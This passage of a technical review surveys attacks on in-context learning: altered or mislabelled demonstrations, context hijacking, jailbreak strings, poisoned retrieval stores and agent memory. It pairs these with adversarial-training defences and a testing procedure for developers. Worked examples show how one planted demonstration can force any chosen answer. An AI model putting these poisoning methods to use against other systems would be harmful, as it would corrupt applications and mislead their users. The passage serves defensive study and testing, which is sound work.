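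Across several datasets and attacks, prompts raised accuracy under attack by an average of 8 points and barely changed clean accuracy, so they improved robustness and not just ability at the task. The table shows results for a small RoBERTa model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where TextFooler ran a new search against each version.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
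| New layers | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| New layers, without the largest one | 81.3% | 37.4% |
| Prompt, one wording | 81.9% | 35.9% |
| Prompt, four wordings | 82.0% | 42.9% |
| Prompt, with random names as answers | 80.9% | 42.1% |
| Prompt, four wordings, with adversarial training | 81.1% | 52.2% |

Removing the largest new layer helped as much as using a single prompt wording. So on this task, a good part of the benefit comes from having fewer random weights, and most of the rest comes from averaging over four prompts. The choice of answer words made hardly any difference, since after fine-tuning "jack" and "john" worked about as well as words that fit the question.

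The original training matters too. When Raman and colleagues started from an untrained RoBERTa model, prompts gave no advantage (accuracy under attack was 11.7% with prompts and 14.8% with new layers). They conclude that filling in a blank works because it matches what the model learned to do in its original training.

In-context learning adds no random layers and resembles the model's original training, so it might share these advantages. Raman and colleagues didn't test that, and all their models had fewer than a billion weights. The attacks also made some of the texts harder for people. Annotators answered 85% of the clean questions correctly and 74% of the altered ones, so the models' true accuracy under attack is probably somewhat higher than measured.

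### Training a model to use demonstrations

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model depends on its demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* found that training with similar examples encourages copying, and it also tracks how a model's use of demonstrations develops during training. One measure compares the model's answers with and without random demonstrations, to show how much of the task is in the weights. Another tests whether the model uses a close paraphrase of the query when one is included among the demonstrations.

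Models fine-tuned on prompts with random demonstrations learned the task in their weights and steadily lost the ability to use a helpful example. In translation with very similar demonstrations, they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations, which did worse than the untuned models.

To measure copying, the experimenters shuffled the answers so that every input had a wrong one. A model that matches inputs carefully should give the wrong answer now paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies blindly may give any of the others.

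The training mixture that worked best combined prompts with random demonstrations, prompts with demonstrations similar to the query, and prompts with one similar demonstration among random ones. The experimenters also inserted paraphrases of the query, because small datasets rarely contain a close match. The exact proportions made little difference within the range tested.

These experiments vary how related the demonstrations are and don't include an attacker, but they suggest how the models would respond to an attack. A model trained with random demonstrations would probably resist corrupted ones because it hardly uses demonstrations at all. A model trained only with similar demonstrations might copy a planted answer. Training on a mixture of both might not help against a carefully planted example, since the model learns to rely on a demonstration that closely matches the query, and an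 attacker who knows the query could write one.

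## Does the robustness come from the training or from the demonstrations?

In small transformers trained on simple numerical tasks, robustness comes from both the training and the demonstrations. Training determines how the model uses its demonstrations, and changing the training alone can make the model resist an attack that would otherwise succeed. But a robustly trained model still needs enough demonstrations to work out the task.

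Experiments on these models can answer the question more clearly than experiments on real language models because the researcher controls every part. The researcher can invent a family of tasks, train one model normally and another on attacked examples, and then give both the same demonstrations and attack. Any systematic difference in robustness must then come from the training.

### One changed demonstration

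In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) study regression tasks like those in Zhang and colleagues' theory, but without noise. The right answer for an input $x$ is the dot product $w \cdot x$ (the sum of the products of matching entries), where $w$ is a hidden list of coefficients. Every task has new random coefficients, so the model has to infer them from the demonstrations.

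They begin with a one-layer linear transformer. It has a single attention layer and leaves out softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Earlier theoretical work had shown that training teaches such a model to perform one step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data. Starting from coefficients of zero, a step of size $\eta$ on the squared error gives

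$$w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Each demonstration therefore contributes its label times its dot product with the query. (In general the model also learns a matrix that reshapes the inputs, but a plain step size is enough for an example.)

Suppose the hidden coefficients are (2, 1), the query is (1, 1) and the step size is 1/3. The right answer is 3.

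| Demonstration | Label | Dot product with query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 9, so the model predicts 3, which is correct. To make it predict −10, an attacker needs a total of −30. The other demonstrations contribute 3, so the third has to contribute −33. Changing its label from 3 to −16.5 does this, because −16.5 × 2 = −33. The attacker could also keep the label at 3 and change the input to (−5.5, −5.5), whose dot product with the query is −11.

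The same calculation works for any target. Anwar and colleagues prove that, at every stage of the model's training, an attacker can force any output by replacing a single demonstration. Changing only the label of the fourth demonstration in the table can't do this, because the dot product of its input with the query is zero, but this almost never happens with random inputs.

More training of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model has learned a procedure that is accurate on clean data but can't detect or discard outliers. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for regression, has a similar weakness. The model's weakness therefore comes from how its weights use the demonstrations, and choosing different clean demonstrations wouldn't remove it.

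### Larger models and adversarial training

Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers with the same design as GPT-2, usually with eight layers, on regression tasks with 20 numbers per input and 40 demonstrations. There is no formula for the attack on these models, so they searched for it using gradients. Changing the input of one demonstration was enough to bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target, but attacks on labels generally had to change several labels.

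They then trained these models on prompts in which an attacker had changed either one or three demonstrations. Training with three changed demonstrations made the models much more robust to attacks that changed seven, especially when the attacker changed the inputs. Training against input attacks made the models only modestly more robust to label attacks, and vice versa. Clean accuracy fell moderately after training against label attacks and very slightly after training against input attacks.

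Adding 100,000 adversarial training steps to a normally trained model worked about as well as training one adversarially from scratch for 500,000 steps. This is encouraging for repairing existing models, although these were regression models, which have far less to relearn than language models.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to a transformer that chooses actions after reading a record of earlier actions and their rewards. Attackers learn to falsify the rewards while the model learns to find the best action anyway. The rewards act much like labels in a demonstration, so the method is adversarial training against something close to label flipping.

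Anwar and colleagues also compared models that differed only in their random starting weights. Among models with three or six layers, demonstrations altered to fool one model usually fooled the others. The attacks transferred poorly between larger models, even though these were about equally accurate on normal tasks. The larger models may have learned different procedures for the same task. If so, demonstrations that are harmless to one model could mislead another trained the same way, and accuracy on normal tasks wouldn't reveal the difference.

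Attacks calculated from the one-step formula made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't make them output the number the attacker chose. These models therefore probably don't perform a single gradient step, and the worked example explains their weakness only by analogy.

### A fixed number or a fixed proportion?

The attacker in the worked example can change a label to any value. If no label could change by more than $c$, changing the third label would move the prediction by at most $2c/3$.

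Now repeat the four demonstrations ten times, which gives 40, and reduce the step size to 1/30 so that the clean prediction is still 3. There are three cases to compare:

| Demonstrations | Copies of the third one changed | Largest change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $0.67c$ |
| 40 | 1 | $0.07c$ |
| 40 | 10 | $0.67c$ |

A longer prompt dilutes one bad demonstration by a factor of ten, but it gives no protection if the attacker still controls a quarter of the prompt. (An attacker with no limit can still force −10 by changing one label in 40, but the label has to be −192.)

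Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in their eight-layer models. Longer prompts could improve robustness when the number of changed demonstrations was fixed, but made almost no difference when the proportion was fixed. This helps explain the earlier results for advICL, which could alter every demonstration and so could make more changes as the prompt grew.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of training. Each model was tested with the same number of demonstrations per prompt as in its training, so the models tested on longer prompts had also been trained on longer ones. Testing one trained model at several prompt lengths would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra demonstrations alone.

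### How adversarial training changes the step

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, object that unlimited changes are unrealistic because someone attacking a language model can choose only from a finite vocabulary. In their setup, the attacker can move the inputs of some demonstrations by at most a distance $\epsilon$ but can't change the labels. They then work out which weights a one-layer linear transformer learns when trained on such attacks.

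If every input has $d$ independent entries with variance 1, and the attacker changes $m$ of $K$ demonstrations, the trained model multiplies the average contribution by

$$s = \frac{1}{\dfrac{K+1+d}{K} + \epsilon^2 d \left(\dfrac{m}{K}\right)^2}.$$

The attack enters through $m/K$, the proportion of changed demonstrations. With $d = 20$, $K = 40$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the multiplier is 0.66 after normal training, 0.58 after training with four changed demonstrations, and 0.15 with 20. (The formula minimises an upper limit on the attacked error, because the exact problem is too hard to solve.)

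Adversarial training thus protects this model by making it rely less on all its demonstrations, even clean ones. On clean prompts, its average prediction is $s$ times the right answer, so when $s = 0.15$ it predicts about 1.5 if the answer is 10. If $s$ were zero, the model would answer zero to every prompt, and no change to the demonstrations could affect its answer.

Fu and colleagues also prove that training on about $\sqrt{M}$ changed demonstrations can be enough to keep their upper bound on the error from growing when the attacker changes $M$. This fits the finding that training against three changed demonstrations helped against seven. But the bound is always at least four times the error of a model that answers zero to everything, so it can't show that the trained model does better than that model.

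They tested the idea on five language models, using jailbreaks that add a string of meaningless text to a harmful request to get the model to comply. Training on strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced the success of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every setting. The predicted relationship between training length and attack length held for all five models when training and testing used the same attack, but often failed when the attacks differed. These strings aren't demonstrations, so the results support the theory only loosely.

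Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend the analysis to a form of training that needs less computation because it alters the text's embeddings instead of searching for words. In the simplest case, where the embedding leaves the inputs unchanged, their solution is the formula above with every demonstration changed. Moving all 40 demonstrations by 0.1 then has the same effect on $s$ as moving four of them by 1.

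Larger changes to the embeddings in training provably lower an upper limit on the error when an attacker changes the original inputs. This explains how training on altered embeddings, which correspond to no real text, can protect against altered text. But larger changes also shrink the model's predictions towards zero, so the proof doesn't show how much useful learning remains.

In tests on real models, this training sometimes greatly reduced the quality of answers. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of one jailbreak attack from 74.6% to 7.4%, but a judge then preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model only 16% of the time, down from 91%. When Fu and Wang added a term that evens out the strength of the embedding's directions, that share rose to 29% with almost the same protection. But they also reduced the weight on attacked examples from 0.5 to 0.1 in that version,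 which alone might explain the improvement.

### Clean demonstrations and an attacked query

Shrinking every prediction by the same factor can't protect a binary classifier, because its answer depends only on the prediction's sign, which stays the same. To resist an attack on the query, the model has to change the relative weight it gives to each feature.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, show how training can produce robustness in a one-layer linear transformer. Their inputs have strong features, which an attacker can't easily hide, and many weak ones, which are each tiny but also predict the right label. The demonstrations are always clean.

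In one test, each input had 10 strong features with an average size of 1 and 90 weak ones with an average size of 0.1. The attacker could change every feature by up to 0.2. A normally trained model gives all features equal weight, so the evidence for the right answer adds up to 10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1 = 19. The attacker can subtract 100 × 0.2 = 20, which is enough to reverse the answer.

The adversarially trained model weights each feature roughly by its strength in the demonstrations. With 10 features of strength 1 and 90 of strength 0.1, the evidence for the correct answer is 10 × 1 × 1 + 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.9. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.2 can subtract at most 0.2 × (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.1) = 3.8, so the answer stays the same. In the experiment, the attack reduced the normal model's accuracy from 100% to 0% and the adversarially trained model's from 99% to 95%.

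More generally, suppose strong features are $\alpha/\beta$ times as large as weak ones and the attacker can change each feature by about the size of a weak one. Ignoring constants, the normal model becomes vulnerable when there are $\alpha/\beta$ weak features for every strong one, while the adversarially trained model stays robust until there are about $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. If strong features are 20 times as large, the threshold is 20 for the normal model and 400 for the adversarially trained one.

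The comparison is less clean than it looks, though, because only one of the two models uses its demonstrations. In the formula for the normal model, the demonstrations only multiply the prediction by a positive number, so they can never change the answer. The demonstrations weren't needed in training, because every feature pointed to the right label.

If the attack used in adversarial training is strong enough, the best weights for this one-layer model are all zero, so it learns nothing. With very many weak features, this happens even for small attacks.

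The method also worked on images, where the model had to tell two classes apart in each task. On handwritten digits, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94% to 93%. The benefit was smaller on small photographs, where accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 34% and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

### How close to the best possible?

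*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) removes the main weakness of that comparison by giving the model tasks that it can't solve without demonstrations. The inputs form two clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, one for each label, and each new task randomly rotates the pair. The clouds' shape and distance from the origin stay the same across tasks, so the model can learn these from training, but it has to find the rotation from the demonstrations.

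For an unrotated task, let $\mu$ be the average input for one label and $\Sigma$ the matrix of variances. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a list of weights $h$, its direction, and reads off the sign. Normal training leads towards the first of these directions and adversarial training towards the second:

$$h_{\text{std}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad h_{\text{rob}} = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{with } \tau \,\|h_{\text{rob}}\| = r.$$

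Here $r$ is the attack radius, the furthest the attacker may move the query, and $\tau$ grows with it. The standard direction divides each feature's average by its variance, so a small feature gets a large weight if it is very consistent. Adding $\tau$ to the variance limits that weight. The error of any direction $h$ under attack is

$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left( -\frac{\mu \cdot h - r\|h\|}{\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma h}} \right),$$

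where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Setting $r = 0$ gives the clean error.

In an example with two features, the averages are 2 and 0.1, the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the attack radius is 1.005. The standard direction is $h$ = (2/1, 0.1/0.01) = (2, 10), which relies heavily on the second feature because it hardly varies. The score along $h$ has mean $\mu \cdot h = 5$ and standard deviation 2.24, so the clean error is $\Phi(-2.24)$, or 1.3%. The length of $h$ is about 10.2, so the attack subtracts 10.25 from the mean and raises the error to $\Phi(2.35)$, or 99%.

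For the robust direction $\tau$ is almost exactly 1, which gives (2/2, 0.1/1.01) = (1, 0.099).

| Direction | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, (2, 10) | 1.3% | 99% |
| Robust, (1, 0.099) | 2.2% | 16% |

The robust direction makes slightly more mistakes on clean queries but far fewer on attacked ones. No classifier could do better than 16% against this attacker, even if it knew the task exactly.

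Kumano proves that an adversarially trained linear transformer with enough layers approaches this optimum on tasks it has never seen. With high probability, the gap is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N},$$

where $T$ is the number of training tasks and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The first term shrinks only with more training and the second only with more demonstrations. A normally trained model keeps a fixed gap even with unlimited training tasks and demonstrations. In the worked example the gap would be about 83 points.

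Adversarial training would not help if both features had a variance of 1, because the two directions would then be multiples of each other and normal training would already be as robust as possible. How much adversarial training helps therefore depends on whether the task has small, consistent features to exploit.

Experiments with ten-layer linear transformers on inputs of 100 numbers come close to the crossed design described earlier, since they vary both the training and the number of demonstrations:

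| Demonstrations | Normal training, clean | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 500 | 98.7% | 39.6% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The effect of more demonstrations on robustness depended on the training. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy under attack by about 10 points after adversarial training and lowered it by about 18 points after normal training. The normally trained model probably got worse because more demonstrations let it estimate the fragile direction more precisely.

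With only ten demonstrations, the two kinds of training gave similar results. Kumano proves that robust prediction can need many more demonstrations. In one setting, a single demonstration is enough to get within a fixed distance of the best clean error, but getting equally close to the best attacked error takes a number of demonstrations that grows with $\sqrt{d}$.

The table warrants some caution because the normally trained models varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 21 points at 50 demonstrations. Each row also uses models newly trained with that number of demonstrations, so the rows differ in training as well as in the prompt.

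Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on photographs. Each task had 100 demonstrations of two kinds of object that the model hadn't seen in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The attacker altered a compressed numerical summary of each photograph, not its pixels, so these figures don't show how accurate the models would be if the pixels were altered.

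### Does depth help?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, find that deeper models are harder to mislead with true statements. They repeated "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" in a prompt, then had GPT-2 models complete a sentence about his best sport. The 12-layer model switched from "tennis" to "basketball" after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after 11. The deeper models also have more weights per layer, so depth may not be the only cause.

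Their theory treats a linear transformer with $L$ layers as taking $L$ gradient steps. The steps start from a rough answer stored in the weights, which represents what the model remembers from training. If the model trained on prompts with $n$ demonstrations, the best step size is about $1/(nL)$. The attacker fills the prompt with $N$ copies of a demonstration that closely resembles the query but correctly has the opposite label, much like the negated film reviews that misled LLaMA-2. The error is then at most

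$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{a}{L}\right)^L, \qquad a \approx \frac{Nd}{n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The error limit falls as the bracketed term rises. If $a = 0.5$, that term is 0.50 with one layer, 0.56 with two, 0.60 with eight and never more than 0.61. The theory therefore predicts that depth helps, but that most of the benefit comes from the first few layers.

It also treats the length of the training prompts as a separate factor. A model trained on longer prompts takes smaller steps, so each misleading demonstration moves it less from what it has already learned. The model is robust partly because it learns less from the prompt.

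Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding layers. This is compatible with the result from Li and colleagues because the attacks differ. The attacker in Anwar and colleagues can insert false data of any size, while the attacker in Li and colleagues has to use correct labels. The tasks in Anwar and colleagues also have coefficients that average zero, which leaves the model no remembered answer to fall back on. A deeper model may resist mild but misleading evidence better and still have no defence against an extreme outlier. The capacity bound from Zhang and colleagues doesn't settle whether depth helps, since it concerns the width of attention heads and not the number of layers.

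In Kumano's experiments, adversarially trained models also became more robust with depth, but models with only two layers came close to the optimum. The proof assumes ten layers for that data.

### What linear models leave out

Linear transformers lack softmax attention and the other non-linear layers of a language model. The softmax experiments on images suggest that the benefit of adversarial training doesn't depend on this simplification, but they used six-layer models and tasks with only two classes.

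The one-layer models also treat the demonstrations as an unordered set, so they can't reproduce the effects of order and position seen in real language models. Their prompts contain no instructions, and their labels are numbers with no meaning of their own. A language model can use the meaning of "negative" to recognize that it is the wrong label for a glowing review, but a regression model can't check its labels this way.

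The theory also lets an attacker move an input in any direction up to a set distance, whereas someone attacking a prompt has to choose among actual words. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its numerical representation, so a proof that a model withstands attacks within a given radius doesn't directly establish how many word changes it can withstand.

In Kumano's proofs, even the unseen tasks are rotated copies of the training tasks, with the same averages and variances. The tasks people give a language model don't share this kind of structure. It is also still unknown how much adversarial pretraining would help at the scale of modern language models.

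## What does the distinction change for people who write prompts?

People who write prompts can use the distinction to decide which attacks to test for. An attacker can only use the parts of a prompt that an outsider can write or edit. A company that writes its own examples mainly has to test for attacks on the query, while a company that collects examples from customers has to test for attacks on both the query and the examples.

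### Who writes each part

In a typical application, the developer writes the instruction, and the query comes from the user or from someone else whose text the application processes. The demonstrations can come from almost anywhere.

| Source of the demonstrations | Who could tamper with them | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| None in the prompt | Nobody | Query attacks |
| A fixed set written by staff | Staff, or someone who breaks into the code | Mainly query attacks |
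| A fixed set picked from customer feedback or public data | Anyone whose submission staff might pick | Query attacks, and one corrupted set placed before many queries |
| Examples retrieved from a shared store | Anyone who can add to the store or edit it | Query attacks, tampered examples, and whether an altered query retrieves worse examples |
| An agent's records of earlier tasks | Anyone whose text can end up in a record | Query attacks and tampered records |

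Query attacks also require someone with a motive to disguise the input, such as a spammer who gains a lot from getting past a filter. People who ask a model to sort their own notes have no such motive.

Someone who plants an example in a store usually doesn't know which queries will follow it, so the weaker attacker with one fixed set of examples is often the realistic one. An attacker who later sends a query much like the planted example is an exception, because a retriever that looks for similar examples will tend to return it.

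It also matters which message contains the examples. OpenAI's models give messages from the developer priority over messages from the user, and OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* puts examples in the developer's message. This makes sense for examples written by staff, but a customer's review copied into that message also gets the developer's priority.

Demonstrations can also weaken a model's safety training, so an application that accepts examples from outsiders should be tested for harmful answers as well as wrong ones.

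### Do current models still need examples?

Leaving out the demonstrations removes one way to attack the prompt, and has no downside if the model does equally well without them. The large developers give different advice on whether to include them.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends examples that resemble the real use, vary enough to avoid accidental patterns, and sit inside tags that separate them from the instructions. For reasoning, it recommends that each example give a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* endorses examples a little less strongly, noting that they "aren't always necessary" and that Claude 4.x models pay very close attention to their details. That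 attention could help an attacker as well as the developer.

OpenAI recommends using examples more sparingly. For the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, its *Reasoning best practices* recommends trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output has complex requirements. It also advises matching the examples closely to the instructions, because discrepancies may produce poor results. For a newer model, *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated examples and keeping those that encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. The advice on leaner prompts also covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions, so these figures don't show the effect of removing examples alone. *Using GPT-6.2* has no advice on worked examples.

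Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples, but warns that too many can make the model overfit to them. It also suggests that clear examples can replace the instructions, whereas Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always pairing examples with clear instructions. Google Cloud's advice is safer when outsiders can influence the examples, because without instructions the examples are the only description of the task. Instructions still give limited protection, since Llama-3.3-70B followed swapped labels even when the prompt contained the correct definitions.

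Research supports both positions, depending on the task. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues gave recent models eight worked solutions chosen by several retrieval methods. For most models and datasets, accuracy was about the same as with no examples, or lower. Changing the number of solutions seldom helped, though choosing complex ones gave two models a marginal gain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples mainly show strong models what format to use.

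If the examples in a prompt serve only to set the output format, software can often do that instead. Anthropic recommends settings that force the output into a given structure or, for classification, a tool with a fixed list of labels. Neither requires examples that an attacker could tamper with.

Text classification looks different. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compares prompts with no examples and with four. These are the gains for Qwen3-8B, a small model:

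| Dataset | Gain when answering directly | Gain when reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 | 16.6 points | 12.1 points |
| iSarcasmEval | 10.3 points | 10.1 points |
| AG News | 7.8 points | 1.1 points |

With reasoning, models barely needed the examples to sort news by topic. On the other two datasets, which the study classes as more subjective, examples still added 10 to 12 points. That seems reasonable, since a model can't work out by reasoning alone where a particular group of annotators drew the line between sarcasm and sincerity. Examples generally helped larger models less. On TREC, the question-sorting test, they lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 4% when it answered directly.

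Examples can also matter a great deal in agents. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tests an agent called DOLORES, built on Qwen3-32B, whose system prompt contains examples of how to break up a task. Removing the examples sharply lowered scores on all four benchmarks. Replacing them with written principles lowered F1 scores even more, so a developer can't always swap examples for an instruction.

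Adding more examples to a prompt can lower accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang and colleagues kept lengthening a prompt with high-quality material. Accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below the score with no demonstrations. They attribute the decline to both the prompt's length and distraction from the problem being asked.

The tests in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* showed that reasoning doesn't make a model ignore its examples. A developer who expects a reasoning model to notice and discard bad examples should test whether it does.

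### A test procedure

The tests below use one version of the model, one instruction and one template throughout. Each step depends on the ones before it.

1. Measure accuracy with no demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt should specify the form of the answer, or the examples will get credit for fixing the format. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) does this by asking for binary decisions, multiple-choice answers or short facts with no explanation.
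2. Add clean demonstrations and measure the gain. If there is none, the simplest defence is to leave them out. A missing gain is also a warning that the model may be ignoring its demonstrations.
3. Attack the query, with and without demonstrations. Each prompt needs a new search with the same budget. If the application retrieves examples, the retriever should run again on the altered query.
4. Attack the demonstrations, first changing a fixed number and then a fixed proportion. With 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, the attacker could change one each time, then a quarter (one, two and four). Changing one shows whether extra clean examples dilute it. Changing a quarter shows whether a longer prompt helps when the attacker controls a share of the source.
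5. Make random changes of the same size. If the attack tried 400 edits and kept the worst, the control should too. Unrelated text is another useful control, like the neutral facts in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*.
6. Repeat everything with several sets of demonstrations in several orders. The cross-domain study's few-shot prompts contain 100 to 300 examples that stay fixed, so an unlucky choice could affect every question.

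The searches take the most computation. At 400 attempts per query, testing 1,000 queries with five sets of demonstrations takes two million calls to the model. A developer could run the other steps on all the queries and the searches on a random sample of 100, which would reduce the search calls to 200,000.

TextFooler and advICL can also be hard to use on newer models. They choose edits using the model's score for each answer, and OpenAI doesn't support requests for these scores with GPT-6.2. A tester can use a search that needs only the final answers, or prepare the attack on an open model and transfer it. Both are likely to miss damaging edits, so worst-case accuracy could be lower than they measure. Outside attackers can't get these scores either, so such a test is more realistic, but passing it still doesn't guarantee robustness.

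### What to report

A useful report gives clean and attacked accuracy for every prompt, not just the attack success rate, with the spread across demonstration sets and orders. It should also state the exact model version and reasoning setting, the number of demonstrations and who chose them, how much the attacker could change, and how many attempts the attacker made. If the attacker wants one particular answer, the report should list accuracy separately for each correct answer.

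A model's published robustness score can't replace these tests. At best it is $R_0(\theta)$, or an average over somebody else's prompts. The application depends on $R_Q(\theta, D)$ and $R_D(\theta, D)$ for its own demonstrations $D$, which can be very different from the published score. Yu and colleagues found that advICL succeeded far more often against LLaMA-2-7B with the nearest-neighbour vote than with random demonstrations, even with the same weights.

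The results also may not hold for a later version of the model. OpenAI warns that even snapshots of models in the same family could give different results, and recommends fixing the version and building a set of tests to rerun after each upgrade. A change to the examples is an equally good reason to rerun them.

### When the benefit outweighs the risk

Suppose a company measures 85% accuracy with no demonstrations, 92% with clean ones and 40% with tampered ones. (All the figures in this calculation are hypothetical.) If a share $p$ of requests meets tampered demonstrations, few-shot accuracy is

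$$92(1 - p) + 40p = 92 - 52p.$$

This is above 85 only while $p < 7/52$, or about 13.5%.

| Requests with tampered demonstrations | Few-shot accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0% | 85% |
| 5% | 89.4% | 85% |
| 13.5% | 85.0% | 85% |
| 20% | 81.6% | 85% |

The meaning of $p$ depends on where the demonstrations come from. If every prompt contains the same set, either all requests are affected at any moment or none are. Over a year of steady traffic, 13.5% corresponds to using a corrupted set for 49 days.

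With retrieval, even a small number of bad examples can affect many requests. If 1% of the stored examples have been tampered with and each prompt includes eight chosen at random, about 7.7% of prompts contain at least one bad example. At 2%, the figure is 14.9%, which is past the break-even point. This comparison assumes that one bad example in eight does the full damage, which is pessimistic. It also assumes random selection, which is optimistic because an attacker can write examples that resemble the queries they want to affect.

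Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose a wrong answer on a tampered request does five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, perhaps because the attacker chose the answer. Per 100 requests, the harm, measured in ordinary mistakes, is 15 with no demonstrations and $8(1-p) + 300p$ with them, so the break-even point drops to 7/292, or 2.4%.

The break-even point is calculated from measurements that have sampling error. If the company tested each prompt on a separate set of 200 queries, the seven-point gain has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 points, and the break-even point anywhere from about 2% to 23%. Testing both prompts on the same queries would usually narrow these ranges.

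A company will rarely know $p$ in advance, but the calculation is still useful in extreme cases. If two employees wrote and reviewed a fixed set, $p$ is very unlikely to reach 13.5%. If the examples come from a store that anyone can add to, an attacker may be able to push $p$ past 13.5% at will.

### Checking stored examples and agent memory

A company that wants the benefit of outside examples can check them first. Bodner's tests of the classifier Jev showed that a moderate number of bad labels can cancel most of the gain from retrieval.

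One check that takes little compute is to have the model answer each stored example without demonstrations and flag those where its answer differs from the label. Suppose an attacker has flipped 100 labels in a store of 10,000 examples with two possible labels. If the model is 85% accurate on both the flipped and the untouched examples, it flags 85 of the flipped ones and 1,485 of the correct ones. Deleting everything flagged leaves 15 bad examples among 8,430. If each prompt uses eight random examples, the share of prompts with at least one bad example falls from 7.7% to 1.4%.

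However, deletion removes the examples that the model gets wrong on its own, and these may well be the ones that help it most. A person could instead review the 1,570 flagged examples in about nine hours, at 20 seconds each. The check also misses edits that leave the label correct, like those of ICLPoison or the negated film reviews, and an attacker who knows about the check could flip the labels only of examples that the model already gets wrong.

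Another option is to check the finished prompt and fall back to zero-shot when something looks suspicious. In the company's case, a check that caught 80% of tampered prompts would raise accuracy on those requests from 40% to 76%, and the break-even point from 13.5% to 44%. If it also rejected 10% of clean prompts by mistake, the break-even point would be 41%. False alarms are cheap here because the zero-shot prompt is nearly as good. They would cost much more in an agent like DOLORES, which does badly without its examples. (DARD, which adds attacked examples to the store, defends against altered queries and doesn't replace either check.)

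An agent's memory is harder to supervise because the agent writes much of it. For long tasks, Anthropic suggests keeping test results in a structured file and progress notes in plain text, so the model can resume from them with an empty context. Records like these can work as demonstrations when they pair an earlier request with what the agent did. If a stranger's message led to a wrong action and the agent saved that action as a success, the record may lead the agent to repeat the mistake and save another bad record.

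Keeping a separate memory for each user would confine most of this damage to the person who caused it. Storing the origin of each record would let a developer delete everything that came from one bad source. It would also help to save an action as an example only after something other than the agent has confirmed that it worked.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and strongly recommends auditing them. It also suggests a prompt that makes the model name the file and quote the instruction whenever a skill (a file of guidance for a particular kind of task) leads it to stop or depart from the user's request. OpenAI offers this prompt for conflicting guidance, but it could also expose a planted instruction. It would probably not expose mislabelled examples, which can change the model's answers without containing any instruction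 to quote.
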